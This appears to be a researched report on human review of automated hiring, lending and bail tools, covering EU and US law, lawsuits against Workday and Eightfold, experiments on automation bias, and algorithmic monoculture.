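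The EU's AI Act describes the reviewer's job in more detail. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk tools, which include those for hiring and consumer credit, so that a reviewer can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires employers and lenders using these tools to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article applies to hiring or credit yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

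US federal credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing an application, but does not require a person to review it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, usually within 30 days, that either gives its specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and to state that the agency did not make the decision. US law therefore treats the lender as the decision-maker, whereas the EU's court attributed the decision to the credit bureau in similar circumstances.

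For hiring, the main American rules on automated tools come from states and cities.

| Rule | Tools covered | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Those whose score is the only criterion, outweighs every other one or overrules a person's conclusion | Yearly independent bias audit, published summary and notice to applicants | In force since 2023 |
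| Illinois's amended Human Rights Act | AI used in hiring and other employment decisions | Notice, and no discriminatory effects | In force since January 2026 |
| California's civil rights regulations | Those that make a hiring decision or help a person make one | No unlawful discrimination, and records kept for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| California's privacy regulations | Those that decide without real human involvement | Notice, an explanation on request and, in many cases, a right to opt out or appeal to a person | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

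Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, which also covered lending, but postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

How a recruiter uses a tool's score can determine which of these rules apply. If she gives the score the same weight as each of three other criteria, New York City's law does not cover the tool, but California's civil rights regulations do. California's privacy regulations exempt a tool only if the person who decides knows how to interpret its output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. These conditions cover much of the first two premises. None of these rules requires an employer or lender to show that its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

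### Detecting errors and having time to act

A reviewer who reads the file can often catch a factual mistake, but can rarely detect bias between equally qualified applicants or a wrong prediction that a borrower will default.

Corrêa and colleagues list three common objections to oversight: reviewers may rely too much on the tool, lack the time to judge for themselves, or lack the knowledge to challenge it. The AI Act's training requirements address the lack of knowledge. But they criticise the Act for requiring transparency that can encourage over-reliance, and for having no provisions on the duration of oversight. Without such provisions, a trained recruiter with full authority might still have only 72 seconds per application.

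Overriding a tool can also take more work than accepting its recommendation. Suppose an employer requires a written justification for every override but not for acceptances. If each justification takes five minutes, a recruiter who overrides 30 of 300 recommendations spends two and a half hours on paperwork that she could have avoided by agreeing with the tool.

### Willingness to resist a biased tool

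In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would resist a tool after being told that it could lead them to discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

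The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. To simulate work, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and got 61 right on average. To simulate borrowing, they received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300. They could repay any amount, and repaid 108 on average.

The researchers then trained two models for hiring and two for lending to predict who would be in the top 30%. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score taken from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The generic models were correct about 91% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the fair models. These figures may be too high because the researchers did not check them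 on a separate set of people.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. The AI graded every characteristic of each applicant and gave an overall grade. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that relying on it would ensure that they did not. They paid each professional according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done.

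Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the bias against men disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead of men, and against Italians. They followed the generic AI as closely as the fair one, despite the warning.

The Centre's two descriptions of these results seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", in line with their discriminatory preferences. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow a fair AI as an unfair one. Both are true, because the professionals followed each AI equally little. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared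 with the 50% expected by chance. Following the AI in one pair out of ten and ignoring its grades in the rest would produce the same result.

When Gaudeul and colleagues compared choices between applicants with similar characteristics, a better grade still made an applicant more likely to be chosen. A small effect of this kind can reverse a group's average bias. These invented figures show how this can happen in a group with equal numbers of managers who prefer men and managers who prefer women.

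| How often they chose the man over the woman | Without AI | With an AI that favours men |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who prefer men | 55% | 60% |
| Managers who prefer women | 41% | 46% |
| Average | 48% | 53% |

The AI changes only five in every 100 choices, so the managers largely ignore it. Their own preferences still separate the two groups by 14 percentage points. Yet on average, the managers shift from slightly favouring women to slightly favouring men.

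The example also casts doubt on the study's conclusion that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. In the table, managers who prefer men agree with the AI more often than the others do (60% against 46%), even though its advice changed both groups' choices by the same amount. The real results fit this pattern, because the professionals' stated preferences were linked to their choices equally strongly whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of this selective adherence.

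Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by a generic AI. This is true compared with professionals who had no AI. But the professionals who oversaw the generic models probably discriminated less than the models would have alone, because the models strongly favoured men and the professionals mostly made their own choices. Such independence would also have reduced the benefits of the fair models.

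The professionals may have gone along with the generic AI because its predictions were more accurate and they earned more if their applicants did well. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them discussed similar conflicts at work. They saw their role as representing their employer, expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether its advice had turned out to be right. A reviewer's willingness to resist a biased tool may therefore depend more on her employer's instructions than on whether she knows about the bias.

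### Whether intervention improves decisions

Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. In practice, those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Departing from the advice made their decisions worse, as measured by the performance of the people they chose. But someone who always followed the generic AI would also have adopted its strong preference for men, so the most profitable choice was not the fairest. A law that requires oversight to "improve" decisions has to specify whether that means making them more profitable or fairer.

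The field evidence is also mixed. When hiring managers and most of the mid-Atlantic city's bail judges overrode the tool, they tended to make decisions worse, but giving suppliers of trade credit more discretion reduced late payments. The fourth premise seems to hold for some reviewers, especially those with useful information that the tool lacks.

The right to human intervention under Article 22 could help supply that missing knowledge, because the person judged can give their own account, as the shopkeeper who renovated his house could. The right helps only people who know they can contest the result and do so.

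### Two lawsuits about who decides

American courts are now considering the legal consequences when a supplier's software ranks or rejects applicants but the employer formally makes the decision. *Mobley v. Workday* concerns discrimination, and *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns the right to see and correct a score.

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the allegations of Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He said he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Another was for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing for the same company on a contract. His complaint also quoted Workday's website, which advertised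 "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

Workday argued that federal discrimination laws do not cover it because it is a software supplier. It also argued, according to an article in the National Law Review, that employers make the ultimate decision. Mobley replied that rejections within minutes or hours suggested the tools were making the decision.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed. The federal laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she held that an employer can't escape liability by delegating hiring. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports that she had asked both sides whether rejecting a candidate before the interview is a function employers traditionally perform. According to the law firm Seyfarth, her order distinguished Workday from a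 supplier of spreadsheets or email because Workday's tools allegedly reject candidates and recommend who should advance.

On this reasoning, a human making the final decision doesn't show that a human made the earlier ones. In the warehouse example, a recruiter may choose carefully among the 40 applicants she reads about, but this doesn't help the other 360.

At that stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she did not find that Workday had discriminated or even that its tools had rejected him. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim that the tools had an unjustified effect on applicants who were Black, older or disabled. Later amendments added other plaintiffs and claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she let most of these claims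 proceed, including one that the software screens people out using signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else".

Workday and the plaintiffs are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains the plaintiffs' argument that Workday applied the same screening logic across employers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether it caused unequal results. *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that Workday replied in November 2026 that the plaintiffs can't show the tools affected them all in the same way. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, which the judge has provisionally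 allowed to go ahead as a group, and that she is due to hold a hearing in March 2027. Workday also argues that nothing shows it made hiring decisions for its customers, and that most of them have never used one of the three features in dispute.

This is partly an argument about reliance. Suppose two employers use the same tool, which scores an applicant 2 out of 5. One automatically rejects everyone below 3. At the other, recruiters read every application before they look at the score. The tool may be biased in the same way at both, but it decides the outcome only at the first. According to court filings cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), about 1.1 billion applications were rejected with Workday's software. That total doesn't show how many a recruiter had read.

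If Workday is right that its customers make the decisions, those customers should be able to explain them. The UK regulator found that many employers wrongly thought their tools only supported decisions, which suggests that some employers could not explain theirs.

*Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* avoids the question of who made the final decision. In the January 2026 complaint, filed by Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, two job applicants allege that Eightfold collects information about people from many sources and scores them from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. According to the complaint, employers usually review only highly ranked candidates and often discard the others before anyone looks at them. The applicants argue that each score is a "consumer report" under the FCRA, so they should have had the chance to see it and dispute mistakes. They do not ask the court to find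 the scores biased.

The FCRA's definition covers a report that serves as "a factor" in deciding whether someone is eligible for a job. A recruiter who reads every file and gives the score a little weight would still be using it as a factor. A tool used with human oversight could therefore fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR but still be covered by the FCRA.

Eightfold disputes the allegations. Jacobs, in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company uses information from candidates and its customers and does not "scrape social media and the like". TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that a company that builds software for employers is not a reporting agency, because the law concerns who runs the reporting, not who makes the tool. In 2024, the Consumer Financial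 Protection Bureau issued guidance closer to the plaintiffs' view. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) notes that the bureau has since withdrawn the guidance, but that the statute has not changed.

Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the case has moved to federal court. According to Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*, the court cancelled an August hearing on Eightfold's request to dismiss the case and will decide from the written arguments. By early October 2026, the court had not ruled or made any findings.

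A ruling for the plaintiffs would also affect employers. Before rejecting someone because of a consumer report, an employer must give the applicant a copy and a chance to respond. Employers do this for background checks, which usually come after a job offer. If a screening score is a consumer report, the warehouse employer might have to do the same for all 360 applicants it rejected because of their scores.

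### Objections to relying on a reviewer

The best-known critique of oversight rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green. He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable, because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes, and that this lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the tools. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan and reject it.

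The Joint Research Centre's results support the first part of his critique, since telling professionals about a bias did not make them resist it. Loomis's case fits the second part. The Wisconsin court accepted a secret score partly because it expected judges to use their own discretion.

Corrêa and colleagues accept many of the practical objections but conclude that oversight still seems preferable as an extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. An imperfect reviewer may catch some errors that nobody else would. This argument works if the reviewer supplements other checks, but not if an agency uses her as a reason to skip them. It also depends on her doing little damage, which the bail evidence contradicts.

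A stronger reply to Green is that while an agency gathers evidence, it continues with its existing process, which may be worse than the tool with an imperfect reviewer. The unaided recruiters who scored recorded interviews, for example, were much worse than software at predicting careers. Whether the delay is justified depends on how bad the existing decisions are, so the agency would need to measure those too.

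In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person, such as a reviewer, takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised because of automation, and they received much of the blame.

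A recruiter could be in a similar position. If her employer gives her a day to review 400 applications, and a court later finds that the tool discriminated, her name is on the rejections even though her employer chose the deadline and the supplier chose the model.

The main reply is that somebody has to answer for a decision, and software can't. Corrêa and colleagues argue that liability exists to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing, and that only people can be deterred or pay compensation. But companies can also be deterred and pay compensation. The agency argument in *Mobley* would let applicants seek compensation from the supplier without first finding a recruiter to blame. It makes more sense to hold the recruiter responsible for things she controls, such as whether she opened a file when she had time to.

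The human reviewer Elish describes takes the blame for the system's mistakes, whereas a bail judge may follow the tool to avoid blame. Both have a reason to be cautious about overriding the tool, but agreeing with it doesn't protect a recruiter if people later blame her for missing its mistake.

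## Shared tools, feedback and the people judged

A recruiter who misses a tool's mistake harms people who applied to her employer. If other employers use the same tool, their recruiters have to catch the same mistake, and an applicant whom the tool wrongly marks down may be rejected by all of these employers.

### One tool, many employers

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) examines algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself, but can become one when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, can shut a person out in many places at once.

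Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers, each of which would wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants if nobody reviewed its tool's verdicts.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that all five wrongly reject her |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tools with independent errors | 0.2⁵ | 0.03% |
| One shared tool, always followed | 0.2 | 20% |
| One shared tool, and each reviewer independently corrects 30% of its errors | 0.2 × 0.7⁵ | 3.4% |
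| One shared tool, and all the reviewers correct the same 30% of its errors | 0.2 × 0.7 | 14% |

Reviewers who correct fewer than a third of the errors can therefore give most of these applicants a chance somewhere, if they judge independently. But five recruiters who read the same reason from the same language model might all miss the same errors. No employer could detect this problem from its own error rate, which is 20% without reviewers whether or not the employer shares a tool with others.

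*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) mentions the case of Kyle Behm, from a 2016 book by O'Neil. Employers repeatedly rejected Behm, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, measured repeated rejection among real applicants, using data on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The supplier, pymetrics, scored all the applicants on how they played a set of online games, and recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. The researchers did not have the employers' final decisions, but they counted these recommendations as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

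Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. If the four judgements had been independent, each with a 41.8% chance of going against the applicant, about 3% would have got no recommendation. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% on the same assumptions. The researchers' own comparison, which used the actual rejection rate for each position, also found more repeated rejection than independent judgements would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused people's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in later applications.

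Good screening would also produce some repeated rejection. Five careful recruiters working separately would probably all turn down someone unsuited to the work, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how suitable the applicants were. They also examined an earlier experiment, in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that independent decisions would explain the repeated rejections. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every company to reject. The 10% and 4% therefore don't show how many people lost out because of the tool's mistakes.

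Applying more widely would have helped. In a simulation, the company ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. When the researchers limited the simulation to positions that similar applicants had applied for, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

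Combining results from many employers can also hide bias. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators generally look for discrimination when that ratio is below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio was significantly below 0.8 for about 11% of positions, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. The official example for New York City's bias audits appears to pool the data, which would hide these differences between positions.

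### Whether monoculture leaves more people out

Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate the risk of exclusion. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten go without whether or not employers share an algorithm. A candidate whom the shared algorithm ranks second loses the first job but gets the next one, because the top candidate has already been hired. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, a given candidate has a one in three chance of missing out whether employers share a ranking (two of the six possible rankings) or use separate ones (12 of the 36 possible pairs). *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which models a hiring market mathematically, also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

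This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but it is less reassuring for the people left out. A shared ranking could leave out the same people in every round of hiring, which is less likely with separate rankings.

The answer also depends on the number of jobs being fixed. The number of loans isn't fixed, so a bank that wrongly refuses a creditworthy shopkeeper doesn't have to lend to somebody else instead. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 20% of good borrowers. If their errors are independent, almost every good borrower can find a willing bank, but if all five always follow one score, only 80% can. But separate scores also help bad borrowers get loans. If each bank wrongly approves 10% of them, 41% can find a willing bank when the errors are independent, compared with 10% when the banks share a score.

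Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by the objection that employers who all use one algorithm lose the benefit of combining different judgements, and that they learn little about unfamiliar kinds of candidates because they tend to favour familiar ones.

### Decisions that become training data

If an employer also trains its next tool on the people it has hired, an early mistake can reinforce itself:

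1. The tool gives slightly low scores to one group of equally good applicants.
2. Recruiters follow the scores, so the employer hires few people from that group.
3. The supplier trains the next version on the employer's current staff.
4. The new version treats traits common in that group as signs of a poor match, and scores the group lower still.

Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current employees from random people in its database. If an earlier model had helped to select those employees, the new one would partly learn to imitate it. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether this happened. Recruiters can weaken this feedback loop by overriding the tool and hiring people it rated poorly, whose later performance can show that the tool was wrong. The more closely recruiters follow the tool, the less of this evidence the employer gets, because it sees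 the job performance only of people it hires (the selective labels problem).

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured how much bias a model can add when it learns from people. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

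The model probably amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. A model that finds no useful pattern in the faces can match the most training answers by always choosing the more common one. When Glickman and Sharot trained the model on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every set as sad. When they trained it on accurate answers with a bias of the same size, the bias did not grow. A model trained on inconsistent hiring decisions could turn a slight preference into a strong one, although the experiment did not involve hiring.

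### Bias that people carry into later judgements

A tool's bias can also spread through the people who use it. Glickman and Sharot asked another 50 people to judge the faces, then showed them the biased model's answer and let them change their own. The answers people gave before seeing the model's were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first of six blocks and 61% in the last. People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no such drift.

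The label explained part of the difference. When the researchers presented the model's answers as another person's, people's own answers reached only 55% in the last block. A model trained on people who had drifted to 61% might be more biased than the original, but the experiment did not run that second cycle, so it does not show how much bias repeated cycles would add.

People can learn from a good tool in the same way. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. After they practised with an accurate algorithm, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates in the direction of its bias. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large. This adds to the evidence from pilots that people do not always notice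 their reliance.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute tested whether people keep making a tool's errors after they stop using it. Participants classified simulated tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. The AI's advice was always wrong for samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right for all others. The table shows how often participants misclassified those samples.

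| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it. Doing the task alone first did not protect people once they had the AI's advice, even though they had shown they could do it. Working alone first differs from cognitive forcing, which applies to each case separately. About 81% of the participants in Experiment 3 noticed that the AI made mistakes.

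Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have learned the AI's wrong rule, or they may have been slow to start looking carefully again. In Experiment 2, participants also classified five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the AI had given no advice. Those who had used the AI chose the answer that matched the AI's bias for 2.9 of them on average, compared with 2.2 for those who had not, which suggests some learning.

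The second phase came straight after the first, and the participants were online volunteers doing an invented medical task. Glickman and Sharot also say researchers still need to find out how long such effects last. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites some evidence from professionals, a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Recruiters, loan officers and judges might do the same, but these studies did not test them.

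### Loss of skill

A recruiter who rarely judges applicants for herself may also get worse at it through lack of practice. This differs from learning a tool's bias because her mistakes need not resemble the tool's. The Air France pilots were also out of practice, but there seems to be little direct evidence of skill loss in hiring, lending or bail. The study of the Chinese lender that brought its loan officers back after more than two years of automated decisions might have provided some, but it covered only loans approved after they returned.

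*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes measuring skill loss by regularly testing people without the AI and dividing the change in their performance by the time between tests. A loan officer who was right 72% of the time in one test and 69% a year later would have lost three percentage points in a year. The lender would also need to test officers who don't use the tool, in case the second test was harder. Di Santi and Florida tried their measures only in a computer simulation with assumed rates of skill loss, so their results do not show how quickly real people lose skills.

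### How the people judged respond

People can also defer to an automated judgement about themselves. *For Me or Against Me?* reports studies in which people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and accepted it more readily, when it came from AI than from a person. Borrowers might therefore be less likely to appeal against a refusal based on a score than one based on a loan officer's judgement. This is an inference from how readily people accepted decisions, and actual appeals could differ.

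Appeals can correct a lender's mistakes only if applicants appeal. The bank in the earlier threshold example declined 180 people who would have repaid. If one in ten of them appealed, and the bank corrected all 18 mistakes, the other 162 would still go without a loan. The bank might take their silence as a sign that it had been right to decline them.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that repeated rejection could also discourage people from applying and drive some out of the labour force, but they did not measure this. Their records cover only applications through pymetrics, so someone who gave up would look the same as someone who found a job. Giving up would make monoculture more harmful. In the example with independent reviewers, 3.4% of qualified applicants fail at all five employers, but if everyone stopped after three rejections, 6.9% would pass at none. *For Me or Against Me?* gives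 some reason to doubt that automated rejections are especially discouraging, because people were more willing to engage again after an unfavourable decision by AI than after one by a person.

A verdict can also change how the person judged later behaves. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that somehow makes itself true. This can happen without the person knowing about the prediction. *Humble Machines* (2022) argues that a low credit score can make it harder to rent a flat or get a mobile phone, and that these difficulties can lower the score further. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often this happens.

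*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people made the same kind of choice five times. After each round, they learned what the AI had predicted, what they had chosen and what had resulted. The AI's way of making predictions stayed fixed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's behaviour moved towards the predictions. Someone who looked only at the accuracy figures might conclude that the AI was good at predicting people. The choices were part of an experiment, so the result does not show that borrowers default, or defendants miss court, because a tool predicted it.

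In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) studied what happens when people learn how others have scored them. They found that some self-fulfilling prophecies occurred only when the disclosed score came from an algorithm. They attribute this to people seeing different motives in a decision to override an algorithm's score than in a decision to override a human expert's. Disclosure can therefore do harm. If the applicants suing Eightfold win access to their scores, some who see a low one might start to behave as it predicted.

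### Power over thresholds and wording

Reliance gives power to whoever controls the tool. Moving a shared tool's cut-off changes recommendations for every employer at once. If pymetrics had raised its cut-off just enough to lower the share of applications it recommended by one percentage point, about 42,000 of the 4.2 million would have lost their recommendation. If employers had changed their decision in half of those cases, 21,000 applications would have had a different outcome without anyone announcing a new rule. Bommasani and colleagues do not report that anyone misused the cut-off in this way.

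An employer can influence a model too. Employers that used pymetrics did so mainly by choosing which of their current employees pymetrics would use as examples of success. An employer that wanted younger staff could choose only young employees without ever writing down a preference about age.

Wording can change how carefully people check a tool. In their 2026 study, Vicente and Matute told some participants that an AI was wrong 20% of the time and others, equivalently, that it was right 80% of the time. People who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the AI's bias. A supplier that wants less scrutiny therefore has a reason to advertise its tool's accuracy rather than its error rate. The result also supports Collins's suspicion that the descriptions of the two hiring tools in Dell'Acqua's experiment affected how hard recruiters worked. A general warning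 about errors and bias also helped, but people who received it with the AI's advice still made more mistakes than people who worked without AI.

Human reviewers offer limited protection against someone who misuses a threshold, because there may be no error for them to notice, or they may follow the tool's recommendations to avoid blame. Outsiders may also try to manipulate a tool, and if many organisations share it, a method that works could affect every organisation that uses that tool.

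Hedden and Raghavan point out that monoculture might also make discrimination easier to find and remove, because outcomes depend directly on one algorithm's ranking. But investigators need access to the tool's records. Bommasani and colleagues could find the differences between positions only because pymetrics gave them its data under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto their research. They fear their findings may discourage other suppliers from sharing data voluntarily, and recommend that legislators consider requiring suppliers to give researchers access.

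## What an assessment before deployment would test

The records that pymetrics shared with Bommasani and colleagues contained the tool's recommendations, but not the employers' final decisions. A pre-deployment assessment would measure those decisions before a tool goes into general use, by giving it to some of the people who will use it and recording what they do. The argument for requiring one has three premises:

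1. A tool's accuracy does not reveal its effect on decisions.
2. The resulting harm is hard to see or undo once the tool is in use.
3. People's behaviour in a test predicts their behaviour at work.

### Why testing the tool is not enough

In Dane County, Imai found that the judge's error rate stayed about the same when he saw the PSA, which no measure of the PSA's own accuracy could have predicted. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and how it changes judges' decisions. He concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Similarly, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, point out that finding racial bias in a language model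 does not show that the bias changes users' decisions.

People still need to be tested when the tool improves, because a better tool can make its remaining errors harder to catch. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites evidence that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so clinicians are less able to detect its failures. Testing people is pointless only where no person makes the decision, as with a bank's green and red loan applications. In those cases, an assessor should test the model and the thresholds.

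The claim that harm is hard to see or undo is also mostly right. An employer can't detect wrongful rejections or biased tie-breaks from the performance of the people it hires, and a court can't give back a week in jail. An employer that keeps its records can still undo some harm by writing to people it wrongly rejected, although many will have found other jobs by then.

Waiting for evidence has drawbacks too, particularly if the existing process is worse than the tool. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in policy on general-purpose AI: acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. For a résumé tool, an assessment that takes a few weeks is a reasonable compromise, provided its results are informative about ordinary use.

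### Whether tests predict behaviour at work

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from people who don't make hiring, lending or bail decisions for a living. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that used people's behaviour to measure whether they relied on AI advice appropriately. Twenty of these studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) found that researchers often chose tasks for which data were easy to get. This led to many studies on predicting reoffending and relatively few on hiring.

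An employer can't just adjust a result from online volunteers for experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience limited the drop in that experiment, but the national security professionals Logg studied made worse use of good advice than the public did. Ziadeh and Knoche note that researchers sometimes attribute contradictory findings to the difference between laboratories and workplaces without evidence for it.

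People also behave differently when they are watched. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people searching for a target try to avoid mistakes under observation by changing how readily they report one. A recruiter in a test may open files that she would skip at work. She also has less reason to follow the tool to protect herself, because nobody will blame her for a bad hire.

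A short test can't reproduce months of routine. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an automated system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. A recruiter who tries a new tool for an hour on a quiet morning faces none of these conditions, so the test can understate reliance. An early test can also overstate it, since in Kentucky the effects of a new recommendation faded with time.

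Most of these differences make people look more careful in a test than they would be at work, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. If recruiters miss most of a tool's mistakes when they are rested and know somebody is checking, they are unlikely to catch more of them on a busy day. A good result needs confirmation after the tool is in use.

### An assessment of a résumé tool

Suppose the employer with 400 applicants for a warehouse supervisor's job wants to introduce a new résumé tool that scores each application and recommends "interview" or "reject". The supplier says the tool is right 95% of the time. The employer should test the tool with its own recruiters, giving them the same average time per application as they have at work, 72 seconds. The recruiters should do the test between their usual tasks, and some of it late in the day.

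The employer randomly divides the recruiters into three groups, which all review the same applications. One group has no tool, another sees only the score, and the third sees the score and the recommendation. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the score, and comparing the last two shows what the recommendation adds. The employer can test the tool alone without more recruiters by comparing its recommendations with the right answers. If the employer is considering cognitive forcing, it can add a group that records a decision before seeing the tool's recommendation.

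The test would need fewer recruiters if each one worked under all three arrangements, but Vicente and Matute's participants kept repeating an AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. A recruiter who had just used the tool might therefore decide differently without it than if she had never used it.

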